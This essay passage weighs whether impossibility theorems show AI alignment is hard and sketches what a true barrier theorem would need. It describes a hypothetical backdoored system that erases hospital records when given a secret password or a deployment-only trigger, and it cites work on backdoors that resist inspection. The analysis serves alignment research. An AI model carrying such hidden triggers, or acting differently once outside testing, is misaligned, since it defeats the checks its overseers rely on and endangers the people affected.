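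Other impossibility theorems have different sources. Inferring preferences fails because of a symmetry between goals and planning, majority voting fails because groups can have cyclic preferences, and proxies fail because of the geometry of expected rewards. Filters can fail because some computations are hard to reverse.

The strongest case that alignment is hard depends more on how these limits connect than on how many there are, because a way around one theorem can lead to another. Melo and colleagues avoid Rice's theorem by having a judge check every output, but someone must then put human values into the judge. People's behavior does not determine their values, and combining the values of many people may produce cyclic preferences. If the developers train the judge on a proxy instead, optimization can exploit the difference between the proxy and those values.

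Großmann makes a similar argument about moving from one system to many. He writes that "alignment does not compose", so a group of aligned systems may still behave badly. He cites an experiment in which teams of AI agents met business goals better than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria, but he admits that nobody had shown the individual agents to be aligned.

Relaxing one requirement often avoids several theorems. Suppose the judge only has to block actions that almost everyone would condemn, such as erasing a hospital's patient records. If everyone ranks such an action last, it cannot be part of a majority cycle. To infer that people object to it, we need only the mild assumption that they are not systematically acting against their own goals. Rice's theorem does not rule out a judge that also blocks some harmless actions. None of the theorems implies that these compromises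 can't be combined.

It also doesn't matter much that safe systems are rare. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, recorded in 2019, Christiano pointed out that very few possible programs can do your taxes, yet programmers write them. Yao's claim that safe systems have measure zero doesn't settle the question either, because the points where y = 2x also have measure zero in the plane, and it is easy to name one, such as (1, 2).

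Christiano also offered a different reading of impossibility theorems. In his experience, clean algorithmic problems tend to be either fairly easy or provably impossible. He thought that if alignment is hard, the most likely reason is that every clean version of it is impossible. That would leave messier versions, which take a lot of work but are less likely to be impossible. Learning that no method can align arbitrarily advanced systems would be "not necessarily that damning", because a method might still work almost all the time. On this view, an impossibility theorem about a clean version of alignment should shift estimates of the problem's difficulty towards "Apollo" rather than "P vs. NP".

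I find this more convincing than counting theorems, but it works best when failures are accidental. If an attacker or the system itself can seek out the rare cases where a safeguard fails, a low average failure rate gives much less protection.

### What a true barrier would look like

A barrier theorem for alignment would need four parts:

- an exact target, such as "no input that an attacker could find within a year makes the system erase patient records";
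- a precisely defined family of methods, which stays the same when people combine methods from it;
- two systems that every method in the family treats alike, although only one of them meets the target; and
- some reason to think that a method outside the family could succeed.

Without the last part, the result might simply be an impossibility theorem.

A small example is easy to prove. Let the family consist of all tests that send inputs to a system and read its outputs. Suppose one system is safe on every input, and a second is identical except that it erases the records when an input contains a secret 128-bit password. A tester who tries a trillion different passwords has about a 3 in 10²⁷ chance of finding the right one. So no feasible test of this kind can certify that a system is safe from an attacker who knows the password.

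This is the argument behind the oracle that separates P from NP, with a password in place of the hidden string. It requires no unproved assumption, and it shows that a successful method needs access to the system's internals or control over how it was built. The trigger could instead be any sign of real use that testers cannot imitate, such as news from after the test.

The example is too narrow to be a barrier for the whole field. Developers can read a model's weights, where a password stored in plain form would be visible, and they adjust those weights directly in training. A broader barrier would need an example whose trigger stays hidden from anyone who can inspect the network.

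Cryptography may make that possible. According to Aaronson, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues argued in 2022 that, under standard assumptions, someone can insert a backdoor into certain kinds of model and no efficient inspection will find it. Other researchers have since pointed out technical problems with the paper. A version that worked for language models would resemble the natural proofs barrier, because it would use the existence of strong cryptography to limit what efficient tests can detect.

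Even then, a limit on detecting backdoors might not be a limit on alignment. Aaronson notes that an undetectable backdoor may still be removable. A system could wrap itself in code that intercepts anything resembling a hidden command, and developers might use similar code to disable a trigger they cannot find. A barrier to alignment would have to rule out these repairs as well as detection.

The hardest part of proposing a barrier for alignment would be defining the family of methods it covers. Razborov and Rudich found a common feature in proofs of circuit lower bounds, and someone proposing an alignment barrier would have to find one in training on human feedback, adversarial testing, filtering, debate and interpretability. They would also have to show that the methods stay in the family when developers combine them.
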